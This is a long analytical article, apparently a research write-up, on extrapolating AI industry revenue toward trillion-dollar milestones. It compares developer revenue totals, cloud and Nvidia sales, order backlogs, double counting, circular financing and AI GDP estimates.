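Using all of Google Cloud's revenue would be a much larger mistake than leaving Google out. Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter, twice as much as a year earlier. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), the growth came from AI products, ordinary cloud services and sales of Google's own AI chips. Adding this revenue to OpenAI's and Anthropic's lowers the total's growth over the past year from about 5.5x to 2.9x. The extrapolated total would then reach $10 trillion eleven months later than it would without Google Cloud, even though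 it starts more than twice as high.

Estimating Gemini's revenue would still leave an inconsistency in how the sum treats advertising. Advertisements in ChatGPT bring in $3 billion a year, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI's revenue includes that money. Google shows advertisements alongside AI-written answers in its search engine, but it doesn't report that money separately from the rest of its search revenue, which totals $63 billion a quarter. The forecaster could leave out advertising altogether, which would lower OpenAI's figure by about 6%.

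#### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta trains large models too, but it earns most of its money from advertising, so its AI revenue has the same problem as Google's. Elon Musk's xAI was earning less than $1 billion a year before his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it. Since then its sales have been part of SpaceX's accounts.

Adding the revenue of SpaceX's AI division to bring xAI back into the total could make the total less accurate. Grandhi writes that an agreement with that division could eventually cost Anthropic $3 billion a month for computing power. Including those payments would add $36 billion a year to the total, more than a quarter of its present size, but would count the same money twice, because customers had already paid it to Anthropic.

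The six leading Chinese developers together earn a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, so including them makes the forecast date only about a month earlier if total revenue grows 3x a year. They would matter more if they began to grow much faster than the American companies, but they would have to grow 13x a year to raise the total's annual growth from 3x to 3.9x.

#### When the list changes

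Adding a company partway through a series can distort the growth factor. Suppose total revenue rises from $100 billion to $300 billion in a year, and the forecaster then obtains a figure of $30 billion for Google and adds it to the second year only. Growth appears to be 3.3x instead of 3x, which shortens the projected time to a hundredfold increase by four months. The forecaster can avoid this by calculating growth only from companies with figures for both dates, which gives 3x, and then starting the forecast from the full $330 billion.

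When a company has only just begun selling, however, the total should include its revenue in the growth as well as the level. If a new laboratory goes from nothing to $30 billion in a year, its customers really are spending that money on AI. The exception is revenue that the laboratory took from a company outside the series, which the total counts as growth although customers spend no more. If a larger company buys a developer and stops publishing its sales, the forecaster should remove the developer from the earlier figures too, or growth in the total will seem to slow.

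## Extending cloud AI revenue and chip sales

Google, Meta and xAI don't publish their AI revenue, but they all need computing power. Chip makers and cloud companies sell to many AI developers, so their revenue can reflect activity that a sum of developers' revenue misses. However, it also includes what developers spend on AI that no customer has bought yet.

### What the clouds disclose

By August 2026 Microsoft had disclosed a total for its AI business only twice, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s AI Sales Mostly Come From OpenAI, Disclosures Show*. The run rate was more than $13 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and more than $37 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it grew about 2.3x a year. The total covers all revenue from AI customers, plus sales of AI products to anyone else. It includes everything OpenAI pays Microsoft, for computing and as a share of OpenAI's revenue.

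Amazon first disclosed its AI revenue in April 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the AI run rate of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, at more than $15 billion, according to Reuters' *Amazon reveals $15bn AI revenue run rate as cloud demand surges* (2026). By July it was more than $25 billion. Those two figures imply growth of 7.7x a year, but both are lower limits. If the run rate was actually $19 billion in April and $25 billion in July, it grew at only 3x a year. Amazon (2026) lists AI services ranging from tools for building models to ready-made coding agents, but doesn't specify which of them the run rate covers.

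Amazon's reported run rate for its own chips also passed $25 billion in July, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). Forecasters shouldn't add the two figures, because the chip figure includes a general-purpose processor and customers probably rent most of the chips through AWS. Jassyспoke of selling them to outsiders only as a future possibility.

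Google gives growth rates without dollar amounts. Revenue from products built on its generative AI models more than tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Sales Beat Estimates On Google Cloud Unit Growth*, and rose almost ninefold in the year to the first quarter of 2026. These rates leave out the computing that Anthropic rents from Google, whereas Microsoft's definition includes the computing that OpenAI rents from Microsoft.

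| | Latest AI figure | What it covers | All cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Run rate over $37 billion (March 2026) | All sales to AI customers, and AI products sold to anyone | $33.2 billion (Azure), up 48% |
| Amazon | Run rate over $25 billion (July 2026) | AI services at AWS, with no published boundary | $46.0 billion, up 39% |
| Google | Almost ninefold growth (first quarter of 2026) | Products built on Google's own models | $30.7 billion, up 103% |

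Only the last column comes from regular financial accounts, but its scope is too broad. It includes ordinary storage and databases, and Google's figure also includes office software and sales of AI chips. Together the three businesses have a run rate of $440 billion, up 56% in a year. At that growth rate they would reach $2 trillion in 3.4 years, but much of that might be unrelated to AI.

### What the computing is for

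Cloud companies earn AI revenue from laboratories serving paying customers, laboratories training models, and other firms buying AI services for their own use. The next table gives a rough split of Anthropic's spending, using figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which draws on the company's stock-market filing. The amounts for free use and for training are the outlet's estimates.

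| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14x |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8x |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3x |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4x |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9x |

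If one company had supplied all of Anthropic's computing, its revenue would have grown 3.8x while the amount Anthropic's customers paid grew 14x. More than 70% of the supplier's added revenue would have come from Anthropic's training, research and internal use, and no customer was yet paying for the results of that work.

Investors' money can appear as cloud revenue. If a laboratory raises $10 billion and spends it on training in the cloud, cloud providers' AI revenue rises by $10 billion even if customers buy no more AI than before. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), so investors covered at least $2.7 billion of the computing bill.

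Anthropic now depends much less on investors. It made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so its sales covered its training costs as well.

OpenAI seems to depend more on investors. According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. That is as much as OpenAI reportedly booked from all its own customers. Microsoft did not say how much of the $10 billion was for cloud services and how much was its share of OpenAI's revenue. If that share is 20%, a figure neither company has confirmed, it came to about $2 billion, and the other $8 billion was mostly for computing. OpenAI also has to pay its staff and other suppliers, so investors must have covered a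 large part of its costs.

The part of cloud AI revenue and chip sales that investors pay for cannot keep growing at its past rate. Heninger (2025) found in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* that the total capital OpenAI had received was growing 2.2x a year, Anthropic's 3.5x and xAI's 3.3x. On those trends, the three companies would have received the equivalent of more than 60% of US venture capital by July 2027, and more than all the world's wealth by 2033.

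Contrary to Heninger's assumption that AI labs spend most of what they raise, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed, by Mowshowitz's count. That reserve could keep its compute purchases growing for a year or two after its sales stalled, and the stall would not show up in cloud revenue.

Sales to other firms come closest to end-customer revenue. Revenue from Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, more than tripled in a year, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. Spending by Fortune 500 companies on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, rose almost sevenfold, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Earnings Miss Wall Street Targets* (2026). Neither report gives a dollar figure. Bloomberg's estimates imply that Microsoft sold about $10 billion of AI to customers other than OpenAI in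 the year to June 2026.

This part of cloud revenue may also include sales that the developers' total misses. Microsoft used to pass OpenAI 20% of what it earned from OpenAI's models on Azure but now keeps all of it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*.

### Order backlogs

A cloud company's *backlog* is the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered. Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies put the large cloud companies' combined backlog at $2.34 trillion in mid-2026, 2.9 times its level a year earlier. Cloud revenue was growing much more slowly, so a forecaster who extended the backlog instead of revenue would get a date that is much too early.

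Backlog does not convert to annual revenue at a fixed rate, partly because contracts last for different lengths of time. Anthropic agreed to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years and $100 billion with Amazon over ten, according to The Decoder. The Google contract adds twice as much to backlog as the Amazon contract, but it averages four times as much revenue a year, $40 billion compared with $10 billion. Reporters sometimes mistake the total for one year's spending. The Korea Times wrote that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing in the coming year, but its commitments for the twelve months after September were $70.7 billion.

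Some of the services may also never be delivered, because the cloud company lacks the capacity or the customer is unable to pay (Sky News Arabia, *ما مدى واقعية تراكم طلبات بـ1.6 تريليون دولار في مجال الـAI؟*). Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding It Up* that the largest commitments AI laboratories have made to Oracle equal 9.9 times its yearly revenue. For the data-center company Nscale, the ratio is 3,133.

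A forecast of AI revenue based on the backlog largely repeats the AI laboratories' own predictions, so the backlog is not independent evidence about their growth. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the backlog, and they base their spending plans on the assumption that their revenue will grow 20- to 30-fold by 2029, according to The Decoder.

The backlog does not even reliably show whether revenue growth is about to speed up. Microsoft's backlog rose only 8% in nine months, from $625 billion at the end of 2025 (The Decoder, *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*) to $677 billion in September 2026 (ANI, *Microsoft revenue rises 19% to USD 92.3 billion as cloud growth accelerates*, 2026), while Azure's yearly growth increased from 39% to 48%.

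### Dependence on two laboratories

Bloomberg estimates that OpenAI supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June 2026. Extending Microsoft's AI revenue therefore largely means extending OpenAI's spending, so a forecaster who gets similar dates from the two companies shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

The total also depends on how much OpenAI spends. If its payments to Microsoft stayed flat for a year while Microsoft's other AI customers tripled their spending, Microsoft's AI revenue would grow only 1.6x. Investors treat OpenAI's suppliers as dependent on its spending. On October 8, after a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion lower than investors had thought, CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%. Cape Fear Advisors caution that the timing doesn't prove the report caused the declines.

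A laboratory can also switch cloud providers. OpenAI no longer has to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively. If it moved $10 billion of yearly computing from Microsoft to Oracle, the combined yearly revenue of Microsoft, Amazon and Google would fall by $10 billion, though OpenAI would use as much computing as before.

New contracts cause jumps in the other direction. Jefferies estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied 6% of AWS's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and expected 12% to 18% in the third. On AWS's revenue of $46 billion, that share would be $5.5 billion to $8.3 billion, about as much as all of AWS's AI services were earning per quarter in July. A growth factor calculated across that jump would mostly reflect when the contracts began.

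### Erdil's extrapolation of Nvidia's revenue

Chip makers sell to all the cloud providers, so a laboratory's move from one cloud to another affects their sales less. Erdil chose Nvidia for his 2025 forecast because it publishes accounts every quarter and sells to laboratories, large technology companies and other owners of data centers.

Erdil derived his threshold for the automation of remote work from US wages. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces roughly a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. He lowered this to $20 trillion because remote jobs account for a smaller share of pay in most other countries.

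Nvidia's revenue was about $150 billion a year at the time, so it had to grow 133-fold. Erdil found that this would take 7 to 8 years if revenue grew by the same factor every year, which implies a factor of 1.8x to 2.0x.

But Erdil also noticed that Nvidia's revenue had grown linearly since early 2023, with the annualized figure rising by about $20 billion each quarter. If it kept rising by $80 billion a year, it would take almost 250 years to reach $20 trillion. He considered this clearly too pessimistic, because he expected broad automation eventually to speed up economic growth and investment in chips.

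He preferred a curve between the two. With linear growth, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. In Erdil's intermediate forecast it falls by about 30% per doubling. If the rate falls by a fraction *d* per doubling, the wait is

*t* = ((*T*/*R*)^*a* − 1) / (*a* × ln(*g*)), where *a* = −log₂(1 − *d*)

Here *g* is the initial growth factor, and the growth rate is its logarithm. The table uses 1.9x, the middle of the range that Erdil's dates imply.

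| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Wait from April 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None (geometric) | 7.6 years | Late 2032 |
| 10% | 11 years | 2036 |
| 20% | 19 years | 2043 |
| 30% | 34 years | 2059 |
| 50% (linear) | More than 200 years | After 2200 |

Erdil wrote that any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines, so his conclusion didn't depend on the exact figure of 30%. The table doesn't support this, because a slowdown of 10% per doubling adds less than four years. Nvidia needed about seven doublings, so small differences in the slowdown compound into decades.

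Erdil's own median estimate for full automation was 20 years, and he gave about a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He cited internet companies as a precedent for a slowdown. Their total revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

He also made an argument based on computing power, expecting AI to need at least as much of it as the human workers' brains use. If chips keep improving at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year would, in 20 years, buy about ten times the computing power he estimated for all human brains combined.

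That argument doesn't fit his revenue threshold well. The $20 trillion is what employers pay for remote work, but a chip maker would receive only part of what employers paid for AI to replace that work. If spending on computing is $10 trillion at the milestone, as in Erdil's second argument, Nvidia's threshold should be at most $10 trillion, which brings the geometric date forward by about a year. If chip makers receive a fifth of what customers pay, as in the coding-assistant example, the threshold is $4 trillion and the date is two and a half years earlier.

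### Nvidia's results since the forecast

Nvidia's revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024 and $57.0 billion a year later, according to NVIDIA (2025). In the quarter to October 2026 it reached $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The next table compares annualized revenue with the three paths, all starting from the quarter to October 2024.

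| Quarter ending | Actual | Linear, $20 billion a quarter | Slowing by 30% per doubling from 1.9x | Geometric, 1.9x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $140 billion | $140 billion | $140 billion | $140 billion |
| July 2025 | $187 billion | $200 billion | $216 billion | $227 billion |
| October 2025 | $228 billion | $220 billion | $244 billion | $267 billion |
| July 2026 | $385 billion | $280 billion | $340 billion | $431 billion |
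| October 2026 | $463 billion | $300 billion | $376 billion | $507 billion |

The linear extrapolation held up well for the first year, when Nvidia's annualized sales rose by about $22 billion a quarter. They rose by $59 billion a quarter over the following year, and by $78 billion in the latest quarter alone, almost as much as linear growth would add in a year.

Erdil's intermediate forecast was also too low. It requires growth to slow as revenue doubles, but Nvidia's yearly growth rose from 62% in October 2025 to 106% in July 2026 and was still 103% in October 2026.

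Geometric extrapolation still gives nearly the same date as Erdil's extrapolation, which was spring 2032 to spring 2033. If revenue keeps growing 2.03x a year, it reaches $20 trillion in early 2032. At 1.82x, the average of the past two years, it reaches that level around the start of 2033.

Two years of results aren't enough to tell whether growth will slow later, since internet revenue kept doubling for ten years before its growth collapsed. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending January 2027, only 12% above the latest quarter, which is a pace of 1.6x a year. At that pace, the projected date moves to late 2034.

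### Why chip sales and customer revenue diverge

A cloud company buys chips before it can rent them out. Jassy expected much of Amazon's 2026 spending on AWS to bring in revenue in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has to plan even further ahead. Its commitments to buy memory and other supplies rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

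Chip sales are *capital spending*, money that buyers spend on assets they expect to use for years. They depend on how much more capacity buyers think they will need, rather than on customers' current use of AI.

A simple model shows the consequences. Suppose the clouds need $1 of chips for every $1 a year that end customers pay for AI. Chips must be in place a year ahead, and a fifth of the stock wears out each year. If *D* is this year's customer revenue and *D*′ is next year's, the clouds buy

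chip purchases = *D*′ − 0.8 × *D*

In the table, customer revenue triples twice and then grows more slowly. Cloud providers predict this revenue perfectly, and it grows another 20% in year 7.

| Year | Customer revenue | Growth | Chip purchases | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | | $22 billion | |
| 2 | $30 billion | 3x | $66 billion | 3x |
| 3 | $90 billion | 3x | $108 billion | 1.6x |
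| 4 | $180 billion | 2x | $126 billion | 1.2x |
| 5 | $270 billion | 1.5x | $108 billion | 0.9x |
| 6 | $324 billion | 1.2x | $130 billion | 1.2x |

Growth in chip sales slows in year 3, a year before growth in customer revenue does. In year 5, chip sales fall by 14% even though customer revenue grows by 50%. A forecaster who extrapolated from chip sales at that point would conclude that the boom had ended.

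Bad predictions make the swings in chip sales larger. Suppose that in year 3 cloud providers expect customer revenue to triple again, to $270 billion, but it only doubles. They buy $198 billion of chips instead of the $108 billion they would have bought with a correct prediction. A year later they already have most of the capacity they need for year 5, so they buy only $54 billion. Chip sales triple and then fall by 73%, even though customer revenue keeps growing.

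In the model, there is also no fixed level of chip sales that marks the milestone. If customer revenue grows by a constant factor *g* each year, chip purchases equal customer revenue times (*g* − 0.8), and both grow at the same rate. When customers are paying $2 trillion a year, chip sales would be $4.4 trillion if revenue is still tripling each year, but only $0.8 trillion if it is growing 20% a year. A forecaster who extends chip sales must therefore guess how fast the industry will be growing when it reaches the milestone.

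Two of the model's assumptions matter especially for current forecasts. The first is that a dollar of customer revenue always needs the same amount of chips. Erdil argued in 2025 that this was roughly true. He estimated that AI earned about $10,000 a year for each Nvidia H100 chip or equivalent. That figure had not risen since ChatGPT's launch, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI had automated much of the economy.

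Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing has tripled within a year. If other developers make similar gains, customer revenue can grow much faster than chip sales. In the past year, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about 5.5x, while Nvidia's roughly doubled.

The second assumption is that cloud companies can buy as many chips as they want. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic report that demand exceeds the computing they can supply. During a shortage, chip sales depend on how many chips the factories can make and what Nvidia charges. Nvidia's linear growth up to 2025 could therefore reflect how fast its suppliers expanded rather than how fast demand grew.

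### When a supplier series is useful

Nvidia's accounts are better evidence than a leaked run rate. Auditors check them every year, and the definition of revenue stays the same. The accounts also cover buyers that the three large clouds' revenue leaves out. Nvidia's data-center sales to the largest cloud and internet companies rose 71% in the year to October 2026, while sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses rose 195% and reached 44% of the total.

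Nvidia's revenue covers only part of the chip market, and its share can change. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD. Nvidia's outlook assumes no sales of data-center computing chips to China, so Chinese laboratories could expand using local chips without adding to Nvidia's revenue.

Nvidia's prices can change too. The company keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. If competition cut that to 50 cents, the same chips would bring in half as much revenue, and a forecast that assumes revenue doubles every year would move a year later, with no change in the world's computing power.

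Suppliers' figures are more useful for checking a forecast of developers' revenue over the next year or two. For example, Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If OpenAI and Anthropic account for 15% of AWS's revenue and triple their spending on it in the first year, its other customers would have to spend 12% more for AWS to grow 40%. If the two companies tripled their spending again in the second year and AWS still grew 40%, the other customers would have to spend 36% less.

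The two laboratories are therefore unlikely to triple their AWS purchases in both years unless AWS grows much faster than Jassy's minimum. Their revenue could still triple if they rent more computing elsewhere or earn more per dollar spent on computing. A forecaster who expects revenue to triple should check whether other suppliers are adding enough capacity, or assume a specific gain in revenue per dollar of computing.

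## Adding up the supply chain without counting a dollar twice

Cloud companies and chip makers get much of their AI revenue from money that customers have already paid to another company in the supply chain. A forecaster who wants one series for the whole chain can't simply add up every company's sales, because that would count some dollars more than once.

The research publication Exponential View uses a coding tool as an example. A customer pays the tool's maker $100, the maker pays $60 of that to a model developer, and the developer pays $30 of the $60 to a cloud company. The three firms record $190 in total sales, but Exponential View counts only the customer's $100, according to Exame's *IA já movimenta US$ 110 bilhões por ano, aponta estudo* (2026).

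Counting only what the customer pays comes to $100. So does adding up each firm's value added, which Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives as $40 for the application, $30 for the developer and $30 for the cloud. The totals match because any payment between two of the firms is a sale for one and a cost for the other, so it cancels.

The two methods need different data. Counting customers' payments requires knowing which sales go to final buyers. OpenAI, for instance, sells ChatGPT subscriptions to consumers and model access to companies that build their own applications, but its total revenue doesn't separate the two. Summing value added requires knowing what each firm pays its suppliers, which private companies rarely publish.

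### Exponential View's estimate

*The State of the AI Economy*, which Exponential View published in June 2026, estimates the AI revenue of more than 1,000 companies from filings, executives' remarks, press reports and cloud companies' disclosures. Azeem Azhar, Exponential View's founder, describes the rest of the method in an interview (excessreturnspod, *Full Transcript*). His team modeled the finances of the main developers and of the AI businesses inside Microsoft, Google and Amazon to estimate how much of its revenue each company pays to suppliers. They then checked whether the total was plausible given the number of chips and the amount of power that companies disclose.

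Azhar says auditors did not do this work. His team's earlier projections for June 2026 were too low, mainly because Anthropic grew faster than they expected.

Exponential View's estimate covers business and consumer spending on generative AI everywhere except China. It leaves out chip sales, the extra advertising revenue that AI brings in, AI features in older software, and financing, according to InvestorPlace's *The AI Capex Bear Case Just Lost Its Best Argument* (2026).

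By this definition, the industry booked $110 billion in the twelve months to June 2026 and had a run rate of $175 billion. Revenue was growing by about 35% a quarter, which compounds to 3.3x a year. At that pace, a run rate based on the latest month should be 1.63 times booked revenue, close to the actual ratio of 1.59.

Readers can easily mistake the two totals for revenue in different years. A post on the forum of CFA UK, an investment association, also titled *The State of the AI Economy*, gives the industry's revenue as $110 billion in 2025 and $175 billion in 2026. At that rate, revenue would grow only 1.6x a year and take five years to rise tenfold, instead of less than two.

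Azhar says the $175 billion also includes what OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories spend on training capacity at cloud companies, so it is not purely end-customer revenue. Anthropic alone spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware estimate cited earlier. That is about 8% of the roughly $70 billion that Exponential View's figures imply for the whole industry in those six months.

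Whether this counts a dollar twice depends on who pays for the training. If investors pay, the money is counted once, though it didn't come from a customer. If a laboratory pays out of its own sales, as Anthropic now can, the customer's dollar is counted in both the laboratory's revenue and the cloud provider's, unless the model removes the duplicate. For a forecaster whose threshold is what customers pay for AI, $175 billion is therefore an upper estimate for the companies and countries it covers.

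Training may also help explain why cloud companies receive so much of the total. Business Engineer puts the first-quarter 2026 shares at 82% for companies that host AI computing, 11% for model developers and 7% for applications. In the coding-tool example, the cloud company kept only 30%. Many firms also rent AI computing directly, with no developer in between.

Two years earlier, the hosting companies' share was 89%. If the total tripled in each of those years, the hosting companies' part grew 2.9x a year, while the part that developers and application companies kept grew 3.8x a year.

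### Chips and other capital goods

A cloud company uses up electricity as it sells computing, but it can rent out a chip for years. National accounts therefore subtract the electricity as an input but treat the chip as *investment*, a final product counted in the year of purchase. The cloud company recovers the chip's price from its customers over the chip's life, so adding chip sales to customers' payments counts that money twice, even though the two entries may be years apart.

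Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips, uses them for six years and collects $15 billion a year from customers. If the chips lose their value evenly over the six years, this *depreciation* is $10 billion a year. The table leaves out power and staff.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $60 billion | $0 | $60 billion |
| Customers' payments | $15 billion | $15 billion | $90 billion |
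| Chip sales plus customers' payments | $75 billion | $15 billion | $150 billion |
| The same sum minus depreciation | $65 billion | $5 billion | $90 billion |

Subtracting depreciation removes the double counting over the six years, but most of the total still falls in year 1, when customers have paid only $15 billion. A forecaster whose threshold is based on what customers pay should therefore leave out chip sales altogether.

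GDP is "gross" because it doesn't subtract depreciation. This is reasonable for measuring a year's production, since the chips were made that year. It also means a data-center boom can raise GDP before anyone buys the AI services.

The difference is currently large. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, the economist DeLong writes that in the first quarter of 2026 customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI, while Nvidia received $81.6 billion for its chips and other chip designers about $15 billion. The sum is $127 billion, more than four times what customers paid. At 3x annual growth, a forecaster who compared this total with a threshold meant for customers' payments would get a date almost 16 months too early. Adding the $22 billion DeLong gives for TSMC, which manufactures the chips, would be ordinary double counting, because Nvidia and the other designers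 pay TSMC out of their own sales.

#### Sales against depreciation

Depreciation also helps show whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of the equipment. 聯合新聞網's *兩天就能賺10億美元 最新報告：AI營收已達支應成本轉捩點* reports that AI sales outside China were $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an estimated $21 billion in depreciation on AI chips and data centers.

The $25 billion is probably the hosting companies' revenue rather than the whole industry's, because it is 1.19 times depreciation, the same ratio InvestorPlace gives for the large clouds and the *neoclouds*, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI computing. The ratio for the whole industry is 1.32, which implies sales of about $28 billion, close to DeLong's figure.

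If sales were below depreciation, customers would be paying less than the computing costs, and investors would be covering the difference. Fast revenue growth would then be weaker evidence of what AI is worth to its buyers. Exponential View found that sales first passed depreciation in the last quarter of 2025. The margin is still thin, since the hosts also pay for electricity, staff and interest.

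The cost of a new data center gives similar results. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, and that IT equipment accounts for roughly two thirds of the cost of a typical campus. Exponential View assumes that chips last six years and buildings 14. Applying six years to all the IT equipment and 14 to everything else gives depreciation of $5.5 billion a year. According to Business Engineer, revenue has passed $7 billion a year per gigawatt, which is about 1.3 times the depreciation.

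The ratio depends on how long the equipment lasts. If it lasted only four years, depreciation on the same campus would be $7.8 billion a year, more than the revenue. Some investors expect new chips to make old ones obsolete that quickly. Rental prices don't support that view so far, since Nvidia's H100 chip, in its fourth year, still rents for almost 80% of what it did at launch. But those prices reflect a shortage of computing power and could fall if supply caught up.

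### Suppliers that finance their customers

*Circular financing* occurs when a supplier invests in its own customer and the customer uses the money to buy from the supplier. Several large AI companies have ties that allow this. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and rents computers to it, and Amazon and Google have the same relationship with Anthropic.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab, which spends it all on the cloud company's computers and uses them to sell $4 billion of AI services. Together, the two firms record $14 billion in sales, but end customers paid only $4 billion.

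The $10 billion appears only once as revenue, so this problem is different from double counting, and removing payments that pass from one firm to the next wouldn't necessarily remove it. Exponential View leaves out the investment itself, but its measure includes spending on training, which a laboratory can fund with the invested money.

A rising share of circular sales makes a supplier's growth look faster than it is. Suppose a supplier's revenue rises from $100 billion to $300 billion in a year, while the part paid for with money it invested in its customers rises from $10 billion to $90 billion. Its other sales grew from $90 billion to $210 billion, or 2.3x instead of 3x. A hundredfold increase would take 5.4 years at 2.3x a year, compared with 4.2 years at 3x.

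Measuring the circular part is difficult because money is interchangeable. If a laboratory raises $5 billion from a cloud company and $5 billion from a pension fund, then spends $5 billion with the cloud company, nobody can say whose money it spent. A forecaster can only say that the circular part is between zero and the smaller of two amounts, the supplier's investment in the laboratory and the laboratory's purchases from that supplier.

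DeLong describes many of the payments within the industry as "very funny money of various flavors". Business Engineer argues that the $110 billion in sales refutes the claim that AI revenue is all circular, although outside financing pays for a growing share of the investment. The $110 billion includes some training paid for by investors, so it isn't an exact measure of demand from outside the industry. But much of the $110 billion comes from businesses and consumers, and circular payments are a bigger problem for series based on suppliers' revenue than for those based on customers' payments.

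### AI GDP

Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP" is another way to add up the supply chain. They ask readers to imagine every US data center and AI laboratory on an island that imports its labor and electricity. AI GDP is what the island produces minus what it imports.

The island's output consists of AI services, which it exports, and training, which Korinek and McKelvey count as investment in "model capital", just as national accounts already count research and development as investment. They subtract electricity and human labor as imports. Chips are imports too, but installing them also counts as investment by the island, so buying them adds and subtracts the same amount. The chips contribute to output only later, through the computing they provide.

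| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $18.5 billion | $45.2 billion | $109.6 billion |
| AI services | $27.7 billion | $67.8 billion | $164.4 billion |
| Electricity (subtracted) | $2.3 billion | $5.9 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Labor (subtracted) | $1.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $11.3 billion |
| AI GDP | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |

Korinek and McKelvey estimate these figures from electricity use rather than companies' sales. They start with projections of how much electricity AI data centers use, calculate how many hours each type of chip could run on it, and multiply the hours by the price of renting that chip. This gives $219 billion of computing for 2025. Because there is little data on how developers divide computing between training and *inference* (running a finished model for its users), Korinek and McKelvey assume an even split. They set the revenue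 from AI services at 1.5 times the cost of inference computing, and the labor needed to provide those services at 10% of that cost.

With these rules, AI GDP is between 1.13 and 1.14 times the estimated spending on computing in all three years. Its growth of about 2.4x a year therefore comes almost entirely from growth in that spending, and isn't separate evidence about demand. The even split has little effect on the total. If training took 70% of the computing, AI GDP in 2025 would be $233 billion. With the even split, a markup of 2 instead of 1.5 would raise it to $306 billion.

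The constant markup is the more doubtful assumption. By the figures in the previous section, Anthropic's revenue was 1.1 times its spending on serving paying customers in the first half of 2025, and 6.8 times a year later. The comparison is loose because Korinek and McKelvey also count free use as inference, but a fixed markup would miss any similar change across the industry.

The $164 billion for AI services is also far more than customers paid. Exponential View's $110 billion for the year to June 2026 implies about $64 billion for calendar 2025, if revenue was tripling each year. That estimate covers every country except China. Korinek and McKelvey's $164 billion covers only the US, but it values all inference, including services that companies offer free. This makes it useful for measuring how much AI the US produces, but too broad for a threshold based on sales.

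AI GDP is easier to compare with GDP. In 2025 it was about 0.8% of the US economy. If it kept growing 2.4x a year, it would reach 20%, or $6 trillion, in January 2029. Greenblatt calculated that AI would reach the same share in spring 2029, but he had to assume that each dollar of revenue added ten dollars to GDP. The two dates are close mostly by luck, since the calculations start from different quantities and use different growth factors.

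#### Quality-adjusted growth

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate real AI GDP, which adjusts for falling prices and better models. It grew about 27x a year in 2024 and 2025. In 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion, more than the US economy.

The figure values the AI output of 2025 at what output of the same quality would have cost in 2023, so it is far more than anyone paid. Most users would have bought much less at those prices. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on inference grew about 2.4x a year while its effective price fell roughly 16-fold, so the quality-adjusted quantity grew about 39x.

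A revenue threshold is what buyers have to pay at the prices of the time, so a forecaster can't combine it with this growth factor. Multiplying the $251 billion by 27 each year would bring AI GDP to $100 trillion by spring 2027. The real series would also have passed the $6 trillion threshold in 2025, when AI's measured share of the economy was still below 1%. Quality-adjusted growth could help date a milestone defined by how much work AI does, if the threshold were in the same units.

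### Why market totals differ fortyfold

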